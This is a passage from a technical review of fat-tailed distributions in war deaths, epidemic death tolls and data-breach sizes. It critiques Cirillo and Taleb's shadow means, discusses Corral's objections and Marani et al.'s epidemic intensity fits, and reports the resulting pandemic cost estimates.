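For conflicts above 145,000 rescaled deaths, Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 36.9 million, 2.08 times the sample mean of 17.7 million. Their published parameters give a lower figure. With ξ = 1.5868 and σ = 497,436, α is 0.6302 and αk is 0.0000435, so (αk)^α is 0.001785, the gamma function is 2.339, and the shadow mean is 30.2 million. The parameters fitted to the dual values give 30.5 million. Both figures are about 1.7 times the sample mean.

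The likely cause is rounding. Putting α = 0.6 into the formula reproduces both the published 36.885 million and the 40.384 million published for a maximum of 9 billion. The same table has a separate error at its highest threshold, one million deaths, where the printed ratio is 1.85 but the two means beside it give 1.66.

The correction leaves the shadow mean above the sample mean, as Cirillo and Taleb claim, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. Changing ξ by one standard error, with the scale held fixed, moves the result from 30 million to 21 or 41 million. The gap is wider on raw data, where the formula gives about 7.8 million deaths for a conflict above 25,000, against a sample mean of roughly 1.8 million. This is because the largest raw toll is only a hundredth of the maximum possible toll, and the fitted distribution assigns probability to tolls between the two.

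About 63% of the 30.2 million comes from wars that would kill a larger share of humanity than the Three Kingdoms wars did, and the data include no such wars. The result therefore depends on how the probability declines as tolls approach the maximum, which the transformation fixes by assumption. *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (Corral, 2020) raised this objection when Cirillo and Taleb applied the method to epidemics, pointing out that there are infinitely many ways to impose a maximum and that each gives a different mean.

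The mean death toll of a war depends on how the fitted distribution is capped at 7.2 billion deaths. The mean is 21 million if the distribution stops there and the probability of larger tolls is spread over smaller ones. It is 34 million if every larger toll is counted as exactly 7.2 billion.

Cirillo and Taleb prefer their transformation because it avoids a "cliff", a sudden drop in probability at the maximum, and lets them use extreme value theory without choosing a formula for the whole distribution. These are good mathematical reasons, but they don't help estimate how likely a war is to kill half of humanity. Cirillo and Taleb also write that a sharp cut-off gives a higher mean than their own method. With the parameters above, the cut-off gives a lower mean, although refitting the index under the cut-off would change the comparison.

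### The dispute over the long peace

Cirillo and Taleb used the same list to attack the idea that war has declined. Wars with more than 5 million deaths, in raw numbers, began 93 years apart on average, so they argued that sixty years without one proves little. If such wars arrive at random at that rate, the chance of sixty years without one is about 52%. This calculation probably favours their argument too much, because the average covers two thousand years, and for most of that time the world had too few people for many wars of that size. In recent centuries the typical gap must have been shorter, and a long period without such a war less likely.

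They also found that the gaps between large conflicts since 1500 followed the pattern expected of events that occur at random at a constant rate, and concluded that humanity "has shown to be as violent as usual".

The economist Michael Spagat welcomed the new data set and accepted the rescaling in Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015). But he rejected the assumption that one unchanging process produced wars fought by Roman legions, Mongol horsemen and nuclear powers. Cirillo and Taleb write that they assume no single process behind all conflicts. Yet they fit one distribution to all 565 and use it to estimate the risk today, which makes sense only if the sizes of old and new wars are comparable.

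Spagat (2017), in *Pinker versus Taleb*, wrote that Cirillo and Taleb had refused to share their data, so others could not check it. His main criticism was that they concluded there was no trend only because the data did not contradict a model without one.

He illustrated the problem with a coin that gives 250 heads in its first 500 tosses and then, after some physical change, 35 heads in the next 50. A test on all 550 tosses does not reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair, because 285 heads is within the normal range. A test on the last 50 alone does, since a fair coin gives a result that lopsided less than 1% of the time. He argued that one has to compare the wars before and after 1945 to find out whether anything changed then.

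In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb called the apparent drop after 1945 an optical illusion that naturally follows a very large event, especially when someone has chosen that event as the starting point. He added that the drop would not be statistically significant in any case. Clauset's comparison of the two periods, described earlier, found no significant change either. In the abstract of their main paper, Cirillo and Taleb claim that the data contradict the long peace, but elsewhere in the paper they write more cautiously that the data are evidence neither for nor against a structural change. The evidence supports the more cautious statement better.

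In 2012, Pinker had answered an earlier critique by Taleb. He wrote that the Long Peace describes the past two-thirds of a century, in which wars between great powers and between developed countries became historically rare. He did not offer it as a forecast. Cirillo and Taleb reply that rare, enormous wars almost entirely determine the average, so it is incoherent to say that violence has fallen but the risk of such a war may not have.

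The two sides are partly talking about different things. Deaths in battle did fall after 1945, as Spagat insists, but deaths can fall while the risk stays the same. He thinks the sizes and dates of wars will not show for many years whether the risk has changed, and he would rather look at other evidence, such as the European Union, the decline of conscription and the treaties that outlaw aggressive war. Cirillo and Taleb accept that someone might build a convincing theory of a more peaceful future on such evidence, but not on statistics. Their own warning that modern technology and connections could let a war kill everyone also relies on evidence from outside the data, in which no conflict has killed more than 19% of the world's population.

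## Deaths in 72 historical epidemics

Some epidemics have killed a larger share of humanity than any war on Cirillo and Taleb's list of conflicts. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists the death tolls of 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. By its figures, the Black Death killed about 35% of the world's population in the fourteenth century, and the Plague of Justinian killed about 29% in the sixth.

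These data are cruder than the war data. Álvaro Corral, who has analysed them several times, writes in *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) that they come mainly from Wikipedia's list of epidemics. Where estimates differ, the toll is usually the midpoint of the lowest and the highest. For the Spanish flu, it is 58.5 million, the midpoint of 17 million and 100 million. The toll for COVID-19 is only 133,500 because the list stops in April 2020. By the end of 2023 the disease had killed more than seven million people, according to *Universal behavior of the Covid-19 tails* (2024).

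The median death toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for 39% of all deaths on the list, about three times the Second World War's share of deaths in the list of conflicts.

### A generalized Pareto fit to 25 epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb used the same method as in their war study, fitting a GPD to the dual values of the 25 epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths (34.7% of the list). The fitted shape ξ is 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, and the scale β is 1,174,700 deaths. The tail index, 1/ξ, is therefore about 0.62.

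The estimated tail index for epidemic deaths is close to the 0.67 for the raw war tolls, but it is much weaker evidence of an infinite mean. The epidemic estimate of ξ is only about 1.2 standard errors above 1, compared with about four for the wars. Its 95% interval is 0.60 to 2.64, equivalent to a tail index between 0.38 and 1.66, so it includes many distributions with a finite mean.

Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that with more data on large epidemics, the mean might turn out to be finite. They add that the variance would still be infinite. The evidence for an infinite variance is stronger than for an infinite mean, because the estimate of ξ is 2.2 standard errors above 0.5, the value at which the variance becomes infinite.

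To check their estimate, they made 10,000 copies of the list and changed each death toll at random by up to 20% in either direction. The shape parameter stayed above one in every copy and averaged 1.62, with a standard deviation of 0.10. They also removed between one and seven epidemics at random, again 10,000 times, and report that the mean still looked infinite.

The first check deals only with errors in the death tolls, and it is mild even for those. The low and high estimates for the Spanish flu are 71% below and above the figure they use, and those for the Plague of Justinian are 60% below and above. The check does not measure sampling error, and the standard deviation of 0.10 is a fifth of the standard error of the fit. Removing seven of the 72 epidemics does not measure sampling error properly either, because it typically moves an estimate by only about a third of the standard error.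 The bootstrap they ran for the wars would measure it.

### Hill's formula on the same tolls

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, fitted a pure power law to the same tolls, which amounts to using Hill's formula. He got a tail index of 0.34 from the 43 epidemics above a threshold of 33,100 deaths, and 0.45 from the 21 above about 360,000. At the highest thresholds the estimate exceeds one. The table adds four thresholds to Corral's two, using Hill's formula on the published tolls and α/√k for all the standard errors.

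| Threshold (deaths) | Epidemics in the tail | Hill estimate of the tail index | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33,100 | 43 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 200,000 | 25 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 360,000 | 21 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 million | 14 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 10 million | 5 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 30 million | 3 | 1.03 | 0.59 |

With a pure power-law tail, the estimate would be the same at every threshold apart from sampling error, but here it rises with each increase in the threshold. The rise is suggestive at most, because every row reuses the epidemics of the rows below it, and the value above one is based on three events: the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu.

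At a threshold of 200,000 deaths, the same 25 epidemics give a tail index of 0.40 by Hill's formula and 0.62 by the GPD. Taken at face value, Hill's estimate is more than seven standard errors below one. An infinite mean therefore looks certain by Hill's formula but uncertain by the GPD.

The difference comes from the scale β. In a pure power law, β would be ξ times the threshold, or 324,000. The fitted β is 3.6 times as large, and this makes the curve bend. To see how much, take the logarithm of the GPD formula and differentiate it with respect to the logarithm of the toll x. With threshold u, the result (with its sign reversed) is the local slope, which is the tail index that a power law would need to match the curve at that point:

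local slope at x = x / [β + ξ(x − u)]

At the threshold of 200,000 deaths, the slope is u/β, or 200,000/1,174,700, which is 0.17. At that slope, epidemics ten times as large would be only about 1.5 times as rare. The slope rises to 0.40 at a million deaths, 0.59 at ten million and 0.61 at the size of the Black Death, and approaches 1/ξ = 0.62 for still larger death tolls.

Hill's formula gives one estimate for the whole curve, so it averages over the bend. Applied to an unlimited sample from the fitted GPD, it would give about 0.40 at this threshold, the same as for the real epidemics. The bend therefore explains the entire gap between the two estimates. Corral's estimate of 0.34 is still lower because his threshold of 33,100 includes smaller epidemics, where the curve is flatter.

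There is some evidence of a bend in the data for the 25 epidemics, but it is not decisive. The data are about five times as probable under the fitted GPD as under the best pure power law, but the GPD's extra parameter would produce a gain that large about 7% of the time even if there were no bend. If the bend is real, 0.62 describes the largest epidemics better than 0.40, and Hill's standard error is misleadingly small because it assumes a straight line. However, there would then be no obvious reason for the curve to stop steepening at 0.62, just beyond the largest tolls on record.

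### The log-normal alternative

The local slope of a log-normal distribution keeps rising, so its mean is finite. Corral had already argued in a first comment, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (July 2020), that the data are compatible with a power law but do not establish one. In the longer paper he fitted a log-normal truncated at the lower end, because the list leaves out epidemics with fewer than 1,000 deaths. This distribution fits the full range of death tolls as well as the power law or better.

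This is easy to verify from the published tolls. The best-fitting truncated log-normal has a median of about 35,000 deaths before truncation, and one standard deviation on the log scale is a factor of about 36. The table compares the number of epidemics, out of 72, that the log-normal predicts with the number that Cirillo and Taleb's GPD predicts.

| Deaths | Epidemics on the list | Truncated log-normal | GPD |
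|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 or more | 25 | 27 | 25 |
| 1 million or more | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 million or more | 6 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 50 million or more | 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 billion or more | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The two curves never differ by more than two epidemics. Both have two parameters, but the log-normal describes all 72 epidemics and the GPD only the largest 25.

Cirillo and Taleb base their preference for an infinite mean on two plots and use a third as a sign of a heavy tail, but each plot fails for a different reason. Corral simulated log-normal death tolls and found their statistics indistinguishable from those of the real epidemics.

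The maximum-to-sum plot shows the largest toll as a share of the running total, which ends at 39% instead of shrinking towards zero. But the theorem that links a shrinking share to a finite mean applies only as the number of epidemics grows without limit. For the log-normal fitted here, the standard error of the average toll would not fall to the size of the average itself until the sample had more than 300,000 epidemics. In a sample of 72, one epidemic will often dominate the total even though the mean is finite.

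Cirillo and Taleb plot the average excess over each threshold. After they leave out three points at the upper end, the plot rises steadily, as it should for a heavy tail. Such a plot also rises for a log-normal, with a curvature that is hard to see among so few points.

The Hill plot stays above ξ = 1 (a tail index below one) over most of its range. The log-normal would produce the same pattern, because its local slope is 0.32 at 200,000 deaths, 0.56 at ten million and 0.74 at the size of the Black Death. Hill's formula would therefore imply an infinite mean even though the log-normal's mean is finite.

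Corral also used a test designed to distinguish a power law from a log-normal tail. It uses the coefficient of variation of the log-ratios that Hill's formula averages (their standard deviation divided by their mean). This coefficient should be near one for a pure power law and smaller for a log-normal tail.

For all 72 epidemics above 1,000 deaths it is 0.62, about three standard errors below one, so a pure power law cannot describe the whole list. It is 0.75 above 33,100 deaths and 0.72 above 200,000, about 1.6 and 1.4 standard errors below one. Both values are slight evidence for the log-normal, but neither is enough to reject the power law.

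In his 2024 paper, Corral compared a pure power law with versions that stop at the world population in various ways, to see what it would take to tell them apart. He found that most of them nearly coincide up to about a billion deaths, and estimated about a 1% chance that a list of 72 epidemics includes one that large.

That figure is too low. It assumes that an index of 0.62 holds down to 1,000 deaths, which would put fewer than three epidemics above 200,000 deaths, when the list has 25. The GPD that Cirillo and Taleb fitted gives about 25%, which is too high for the past because the world had fewer than a billion people for most of it. Still, his conclusion holds with either figure, because the list contains no epidemic in the range where the curves separate, and a single one there would not settle which curve is right.

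### Epidemics missing from the list

All these estimates assume that the list is a fair sample of epidemics above the threshold, but Corral objects that it is clearly incomplete. The Black Death is the only epidemic on it that began after 735 and before 1485. Eleven of the 72 began in the nineteen centuries before 1485, and 61 in the five and a half centuries since.

The more recent record has gaps too. No epidemic on the list began between 1975 and 2007, but eleven began between 2008 and 2020, and nine of those killed about 11,000 people or fewer. This pattern more likely arose because the compilers of online lists remember recent outbreaks than because small epidemics stopped for three decades. The list also divides epidemics somewhat arbitrarily, counting cholera as six separate pandemics but the third plague pandemic, which lasted from 1855 to 1960, as a single event.

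The missing epidemics are probably mostly small, since six of the eleven epidemics before 1485 killed at least 200,000 people, compared with 19 of the 61 later ones. As with the wars, such gaps make the tail look heavier than it was, and they could have produced the bend in the GPD. If historians missed many epidemics with a few hundred thousand deaths but few with tens of millions, the curve would be too flat near the threshold and about right further out. The true index would then be nearer to the values at the high thresholds, where there are too few epidemics to measure it.

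Corral also looked at the years 1485 to 2000 separately, which avoids the worst gaps. Eighteen epidemics from that period killed at least 200,000 people, and Hill's formula gives an index of 0.42 for them, compared with 0.40 for the full list. Updating the COVID-19 toll to seven million lowers the full-list estimate only to 0.39. The choice of method changes the index much more than either correction.

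### Why the index might be one half

With so few data, a theoretical reason to expect a power law would give it some support. Corral offers one based on branching processes, which describe how an outbreak grows when each infected person infects a random number of others, with an average of R, the reproduction number.

Suppose that R is exactly one and we examine the infected people one at a time, removing each from the queue of people still to be examined and adding everyone they infected. Each person infects one other on average, so the length of the queue goes up and down like a gambler's money in a fair game. The outbreak ends when the queue is empty.

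A gambler who starts with one coin in a fair game has one coin on average after any number of rounds. Those still playing after s rounds typically hold around √s coins, so only about one gambler in √s is still playing. Similarly, the probability that an outbreak exceeds s cases falls as s^(−1/2), a power law with a tail index of one half and an infinite mean.

*Outbreak size distributions in epidemics with multiple stages* (2012) shows that the result holds for any such process with a single type of case if the number of people each case infects has finite variance. If superspreading is extreme enough to make this variance infinite, the same gambling argument gives an index between one half and one.

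Deaths have the same tail index as cases if a fixed share of the infected die. Differences in that share between diseases would not change the index, because the share cannot exceed one.

A tail index of one half fits the epidemics reasonably well. It is within about 1.3 standard errors of the Hill estimate at 200,000 deaths and less than one standard error from the GPD estimate. The argument's weak point is its assumption that R equals one. When R is below one, outbreaks have a finite average size of 1/(1 − R) and very large ones become exponentially rare, as *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) explains with the analogous case of avalanches in a sand pile. The average is 10 cases at an R of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. When R is above one, some outbreaks stop only when they run out of people to infect.

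*Self-driven criticality in a stochastic epidemic model* (2021) proposes one way R might settle near one without being tuned. In its model, infectivity varies over time and has a heavy tail, and the effective R then fluctuates around one for a long period. That would make Corral's mechanism plausible for many outbreaks.

A critical branching process fits the largest epidemics less well. It assumes there are always more people to infect, and Corral points out that an outbreak with R equal to one would reach only a tiny part of a large population. He uses this to argue that the world population is a poor upper limit for death tolls. But by the list's figures, the Black Death killed about a third of the people alive, so some other process must have produced the event that most influences the average.

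Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, suggest another mechanism. An epidemic's toll grows as e^(rt), where r is the growth rate and t the time. If r is exponentially distributed across epidemics, the toll follows a power law. If t = 1 and r exceeds s with probability e^(−λs), the toll exceeds x with probability x^(−λ), so the tail index is λ. Their illustration uses λ = 1/2, a value they chose rather than estimated.

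The argument depends entirely on the distribution of growth rates. If the growth rate r is normally distributed instead, the toll is log-normal, and which of the two distributions is closer to the truth cannot be determined from the 72 tolls.

### What Cirillo and Taleb answered

Cirillo and Taleb do not appear to have replied to Corral directly. Their paper with Bar-Yam is dated two weeks after Corral's first comment, but it mainly answers the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who had urged governments to wait for better data on COVID-19. A figure caption mentions that the log-normal has milder tails than the Pareto distribution, which "has been shown to represent pandemics". The caption treats this last claim as settled, though Corral disputes it.

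Taleb and colleagues make the general argument that a small number of extreme events can be informative, because estimates of tail indices stabilize quickly even when averages never do. This is true of sampling error if the tail is a power law, but it does not help establish that the tail is a power law. With 25 epidemics, the standard error of ξ is still 0.52.

Cirillo and Taleb also argue that the exact index matters less than it seems. Their rule of thumb is that any variable with a tail index of 2.5 or less is impossible to forecast in practice, because its sample average converges so slowly. In the abstract of the *Nature Physics* version, they call the distribution "strongly" fat-tailed, instead of "extremely" as in their preprint. Later work on insurance and risk often cites the estimate as an example of an infinite mean. Chen and Wang list pandemic deaths "modelled by Pareto distributions"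 among quantities with an index below one. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* does the same, but notes about other examples that one can never be sure a real data set comes from such a model.

Taleb conceded more broadly in one of his books that many apparent power laws are "effectively lognormal situations with high variance", and that the practical consequences are smaller than people imagine. A critical review in Advisor Perspectives (2024) quotes the passage. The reviewer disagreed, using an example from stock returns.

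For epidemics, Taleb is probably right about the consequences. The local slope of the log-normal fitted above reaches one only at around five billion deaths, more than thirty times the toll of the Black Death. The log-normal has a finite mean because its probability falls so quickly beyond that size. Over every toll that epidemics have reached so far, the log-normal behaves like a distribution whose average keeps growing.

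## Epidemics since 1600 and the expected death toll

Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics are too few to show whether the mean death toll is finite. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) lists 476 epidemics compiled from histories of disease. The list starts in 1600 because records of deaths became more common in the seventeenth century.

The analysis counts outbreaks of the same disease that overlapped in time as one epidemic, wherever they occurred, so several plague outbreaks in Europe are merged. It leaves out epidemics that are still going on, such as HIV/AIDS and COVID-19, and those ended by vaccines or drugs. Because it is often hard to tell what ended an epidemic worldwide, the analysis also leaves out everything after 1945. These exclusions are meant to make the sizes reflect how diseases spread without effective treatment.

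This left 395 epidemics. Marani and colleagues had death tolls for 182 of them and knew that another 108 had each killed fewer than 10,000 people. They had only dates for the remaining 105, which they presumed from historical accounts to be small. The largest epidemic in the data is the 1918 flu, since the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian came before 1600.

### Deaths per year instead of total deaths

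Marani and colleagues measured each epidemic by its intensity, which is the number of deaths divided by the world population and by the duration in years. They put the 1918 flu at 32 million deaths over three years, or 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people per year.

Measuring epidemics by intensity changes which ones count as large. On Cirillo and Taleb's list, the 1918 flu killed about three times as many people as the third plague pandemic, which lasted from 1855 to 1960. The flu's intensity was about 60 times as high.

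Measuring intensity instead of total deaths can also change the tail index. Suppose deadlier epidemics last longer, with duration growing as the death toll to the power c. Intensity then grows as the toll to the power 1 − c, so its tail index is α/(1 − c), which is higher than the index α for total deaths. If c were about 0.13, an index of 0.62 would become 0.71. Marani and colleagues note that linking the two measures would require the joint distribution of size and duration, which nobody has worked out.

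They prefer intensity partly because it has no upper limit, whereas total deaths cannot exceed the world population. But intensity is unlimited only because an epidemic can be arbitrarily short. A disease that killed everyone in six months would have an intensity of 2,000 deaths per 1,000 people per year. Any death toll calculated from intensity is still limited by the world population.

### The fitted curve and its correction

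Marani and colleagues fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 151 epidemics that killed more than 0.001 per 1,000 people per year, or about 8,000 people a year at today's population. The shape ξ is 1.40, which gives a tail index of 0.71, and the scale is 0.0113. Both parameters stayed about the same for thresholds from half to twenty times this one.

They tested the fit by changing each intensity at random by up to 50% in either direction, which shows the effect of errors in the records but not sampling error. The large-sample formula for the GPD gives a standard error of about 0.20 for ξ, so the 95% interval is 1.02 to 1.78 for ξ, or 0.56 to 0.98 for the tail index. This is better evidence for an infinite mean than the 25 epidemics gave, though the tail index interval ends only just below one. The low threshold also means that small epidemics strongly influence the estimate. The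 curve becomes close to a power law only above about 0.03 per 1,000 per year, and the fit implies that only about 50 of the 395 epidemics were that intense.

To turn the fit into yearly probabilities, they assumed that the distribution of intensities has stayed the same since 1600 while the number of epidemics per year has varied. The probability that some epidemic exceeds intensity i in a given year is then

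1 − average over recent years of P(i)^n

where P(i) is the probability that one epidemic stays below i, and n is the number of epidemics in each year. From 2000 to 2019, seven years had one epidemic and thirteen had none. The formula therefore reduces to 7/20 of the probability that a single epidemic exceeds i. For the 1918 flu that probability is about 0.0035, which gives a return period of roughly 800 years.

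The figure in the original paper was 400 years. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) roughly halved the yearly probabilities but left the shape of the distribution unchanged.

| Quantity | As first published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Shape ξ | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Return period of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu | 400 years | 877 years |
| The same, if new diseases emerged three times as often | 127 years | 292 years |
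| Return period of an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 | 59 years | 129 years |
| Chance in a 100-year lifetime of an epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 | 38% | 17% |

The summary at the front of the corrected paper still gives the old figure of 38% for the chance of a pandemic "similar to COVID-19".

The published 95% interval for the 877-year estimate is 730 to 1,081 years, but it also reflects only errors in the records. Adding the sampling error of the two GPD parameters would widen it to roughly 320 to 2,400 years. The wider interval still omits the uncertainty in the recent rate, which is based on seven epidemics.

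It is also hard to check whether the assumption of a constant shape still holds, because every epidemic in the fit ended before 1946. If antibiotics and hospitals have made the largest epidemics smaller relative to the rest, the true tail is now lighter than the fitted one. In a 2021 conference abstract, written before the correction, Marani and colleagues extrapolated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would occur at least once every 12,000 years if a vaccine took a year to arrive. With the corrected formula, an epidemic that killed half of humanity in a year would occur about once in 20,000 years. Neither estimate can be confirmed from the data, because such an epidemic would be nearly 90 times as intense as the 1918 flu.

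### Two scales and two different means

Cirillo and Taleb used the shadow mean to estimate the expected death toll of an epidemic from their data on 72 epidemics, assuming a maximum possible toll of 7.7 billion. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they report an expected toll of 20.1 million, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million. For all epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, they report 7 million, versus a sample mean of 4.9 million.

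Neither shadow mean is consistent with the fitted parameters. With the fitted scale β of 1,174,700, the shadow-mean formula gives about 57 million for epidemics above 200,000 deaths. The 20.1 million figure requires a scale of about 211,000.

The smaller scale comes from a standard step in extreme value theory. The 25 epidemics in the tail are a share p = 0.347 of the list. To describe the tail as part of the whole list, Cirillo and Taleb define a rescaled parameter σ = β · p^ξ, which is about 211,000. For a large death toll x, the GPD probability is approximately

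P(toll > x) ≈ (ξx/β)^(−1/ξ)

Replacing β with β · p^ξ multiplies this probability by p, so the rescaled curve already accounts for the 65% of epidemics that never reach 200,000 deaths. The 20.1 million figure is close to the mean for all epidemics on the list, while the mean for those with more than 200,000 deaths is about 57 million.

Cirillo and Taleb calculated their overall mean by multiplying 20.1 million by 34.7% and adding the small contribution of the epidemics below the threshold. This applied the 34.7% twice. Applying it once, to the 57 million, gives about 20 million.

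| Mean death toll, in millions | Sample | Published shadow mean | Shadow mean from the fitted GPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics above 200,000 deaths | 13.9 | 20.1 | 57 |
| All epidemics above 1,000 deaths | 4.9 | 7 | 20 |

The error does not affect the tail index, and correcting it strengthens Cirillo and Taleb's argument that the sample mean is too low. But the corrected figure depends even more on epidemics larger than any on record. About 70% of the 57 million comes from epidemics that would kill more than a billion people, at least seven times the toll of the Black Death.

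### Corral's objection to computing a mean

Corral (2024) asked how much the mean would change if the tail index stayed at 0.62 and only the distribution's shape near the maximum changed. He assumed a pure power law above 200,000 deaths and a world population of 8 billion.

| Assumption about the largest epidemics | Mean toll above 200,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| Exponential decline on a scale of 80 million deaths | 2.7 million |
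| Exponential decline on a scale of 800 million deaths | 6.6 million |
| Exponential decline on a scale of 8 billion deaths | 16.3 million |
| Sharp cut-off at the world population | 18.3 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 million |
| Every larger toll counted as the whole world population | 29.9 million |
| Average of the actual epidemics | 14.0 million |

The highest mean is eleven times the lowest. Corral's means are probably too low for these data, because a pure power law with an index of 0.62 would give only about nine of the 25 largest epidemics a toll of a million or more, and the list has 18. With the fitted GPD and a maximum of 7.7 billion, the sharp cut-off gives a mean of 39 million, the transformation gives 57 million, and counting every toll above the maximum as the whole population gives 64 million.

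Corral was surprised that the sharp cut-off gave a lower mean than a transformation meant to be smooth. He traced this to the transformed probability density, which grows without limit as the death toll approaches the maximum, the world population. The power law assigns some probability to impossible tolls above that maximum, and the transformation moves all of it below the maximum, mostly to tolls just under it.

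With Cirillo and Taleb's fitted parameters, an epidemic that kills more than 90% of humanity is about four times as probable as one that kills 80 to 90%. Epidemics that kill more than 90% account for about a quarter of the expected death toll of 57 million. Nothing known about disease suggests such a pattern, and Corral calls it "unphysical".

Corral would prefer finite-size scaling, an approach from statistical physics. Researchers would compute the distribution of deaths separately for regions of different sizes and see how the largest tolls grow with region size. They could then extrapolate to the whole planet instead of assuming that the limit on the death toll is the world population. The method needs the location of each death, which historical records do not contain. He expects it to give a lower mean than Cirillo and Taleb's transformation.

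He concludes that calculating the mean is pointless, because the result reflects the chosen model and not the data. He recommends other measures of risk, but does not say which. Frequencies within the observed range are one candidate, since the GPD and the log-normal nearly agree on them.

Governments still find it hard to avoid using a mean when they decide how much to spend on preparation. Corral's own table shows that the mean varies less than the maximum. At an index of 0.62, raising the maximum tenfold multiplies the mean by only 10^0.38, or about 2.4.

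### How economists treat the tail

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, used the corrected Marani fit to estimate the cost of future pandemics. They multiplied deaths by $1.3 million, an estimate of the value people worldwide place on preventing one death. They then added lost economic output and the future earnings pupils lose when schools close.

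In *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Che and colleagues estimate pandemic losses of $712 billion a year, with $519 billion from deaths, $112 billion from lost output and $81 billion from lost learning.

The sum needs a probability for epidemics larger than any since 1600, and the Marani paper does not provide one. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan cap intensity at 17.8 deaths per 1,000 people per year. This is the intensity of the 1918 flu if its deaths are put at 100 million, the highest credible estimate, and spread over three years. They treat any more intense epidemic as having this intensity, and call the choice conservative.

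Based on the dates and tolls in Cirillo and Taleb's list, the Plague of Justinian had an intensity of nearly 150, about eight times the maximum. The Black Death's intensity was around 15, below the maximum, because its deaths were spread over 23 years.

The published parameters show how much depends on the maximum. The table applies them to a population of 7.9 billion.

| Maximum intensity, deaths per 1,000 per year | Expected deaths a year |
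|---|---|
| 8.9 (half the maximum used) | 195,000 |
| 17.8 (the maximum used) | 240,000 |
| 35.6 (twice the maximum used) | 305,000 |
| 1,000 (everyone dies within a year) | 850,000 |

At $1.3 million each, 240,000 deaths cost about $310 billion. The published figure of $519 billion is higher because Glennerster, Snyder and Tan assume the value of preventing a death rises by 1.6% a year, and they average future losses using a 4% discount rate. Under the same assumptions, raising the maximum to 1,000 would increase the cost of deaths to about $1.8 trillion a year.

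They vary the maximum and other assumptions in their sensitivity tests. Across their scenarios, the total ranges from about $350 billion to more than $2.1 trillion a year.

Measuring size by intensity probably lowers the estimate too. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan count the losses in the year an epidemic arrives, and Marani and colleagues count each epidemic once, when it emerges. The calculation therefore seems to include only one year of deaths from a three-year epidemic, which for the 1918 flu would be a third of the toll.

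*The Value of Pandemic Preparedness*, a set of slides from November 2022, four months before the correction to the Marani paper, estimated the loss at $800 billion a year. Halving the frequency of epidemics on its own would have halved the loss, so other inputs probably changed as well.

Other estimates of yearly deaths are higher. Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite 720,000 for influenza alone, based on outbreaks since 1700, and 2.5 million for respiratory pandemics, based on a model of how diseases spread between regions. That model implies a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 every 50 years or less, while the Marani fit implies one every 105 to 129 years. The estimates differ by a factor of two or more even for epidemics of a size that has already occurred.

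Cirillo and Taleb's list includes 18 epidemics that each killed at least 200,000 people between 1485 and 2000, or one every 29 years. Multiplying that rate by the sample mean of 13.9 million gives about 490,000 deaths a year. Using the 57 million from the fitted GPD instead gives about two million.

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan used their estimate to evaluate a programme that would build enough vaccine factories to vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months of a new virus appearing. It would cost $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterwards. They estimate that its net benefit would be over $500 billion greater than that of waiting for a pandemic.

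The case for the programme therefore does not depend on whether the mean is infinite, because the benefit is large even with a maximum of 17.8. A higher maximum would strengthen the case only if the vaccines also worked against epidemics worse than any in the data. A higher maximum could matter much more for measures aimed at the worst epidemics, because the current one excludes most of the deaths expected from them.

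## Records exposed in data breaches

Lists of data breaches are much longer than lists of wars or epidemics, which should make the tail index easier to estimate. In a data breach, personal information such as card numbers, passwords or medical files leaks from the organisation that holds it. The size of a breach is usually measured by the number of records exposed, where one record is roughly one person's entry in a database. Three studies of these counts found three different distributions.

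### A power law above 70,000 records

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, analysed 956 breaches from 2000 to November 2008, most of them in the United States. The largest exposed more than 90 million records at the retailer TJX. Above about 70,000 records, the probability that a breach exceeds a given size follows a power law with a tail index of 0.7, plus or minus 0.1.

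The paper does not give the number of breaches above the threshold or specify whether 0.1 is a standard error. Hill's formula would give a standard error of 0.1 with about 50 breaches, a plausible number for a list of this length. If 0.1 is a standard error, the 95% interval is 0.5 to 0.9, entirely below one.

Maillart and Sornette compared the power law with a stretched exponential, a more flexible curve that includes the power law as a limiting case. The stretched exponential did not improve the fit above 70,000 records, but it did improve the fit below that size. They did not test the log-normal.

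The number of reported breaches rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of sizes was the same in both periods. The distribution also showed no difference between businesses, schools and universities, government agencies and medical institutions. That stability has not held up since. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) used a later US list and separated out large web companies. Among breaches above 10,000 records, the median was 6 million records for these companies and 29,000 for medical institutions.

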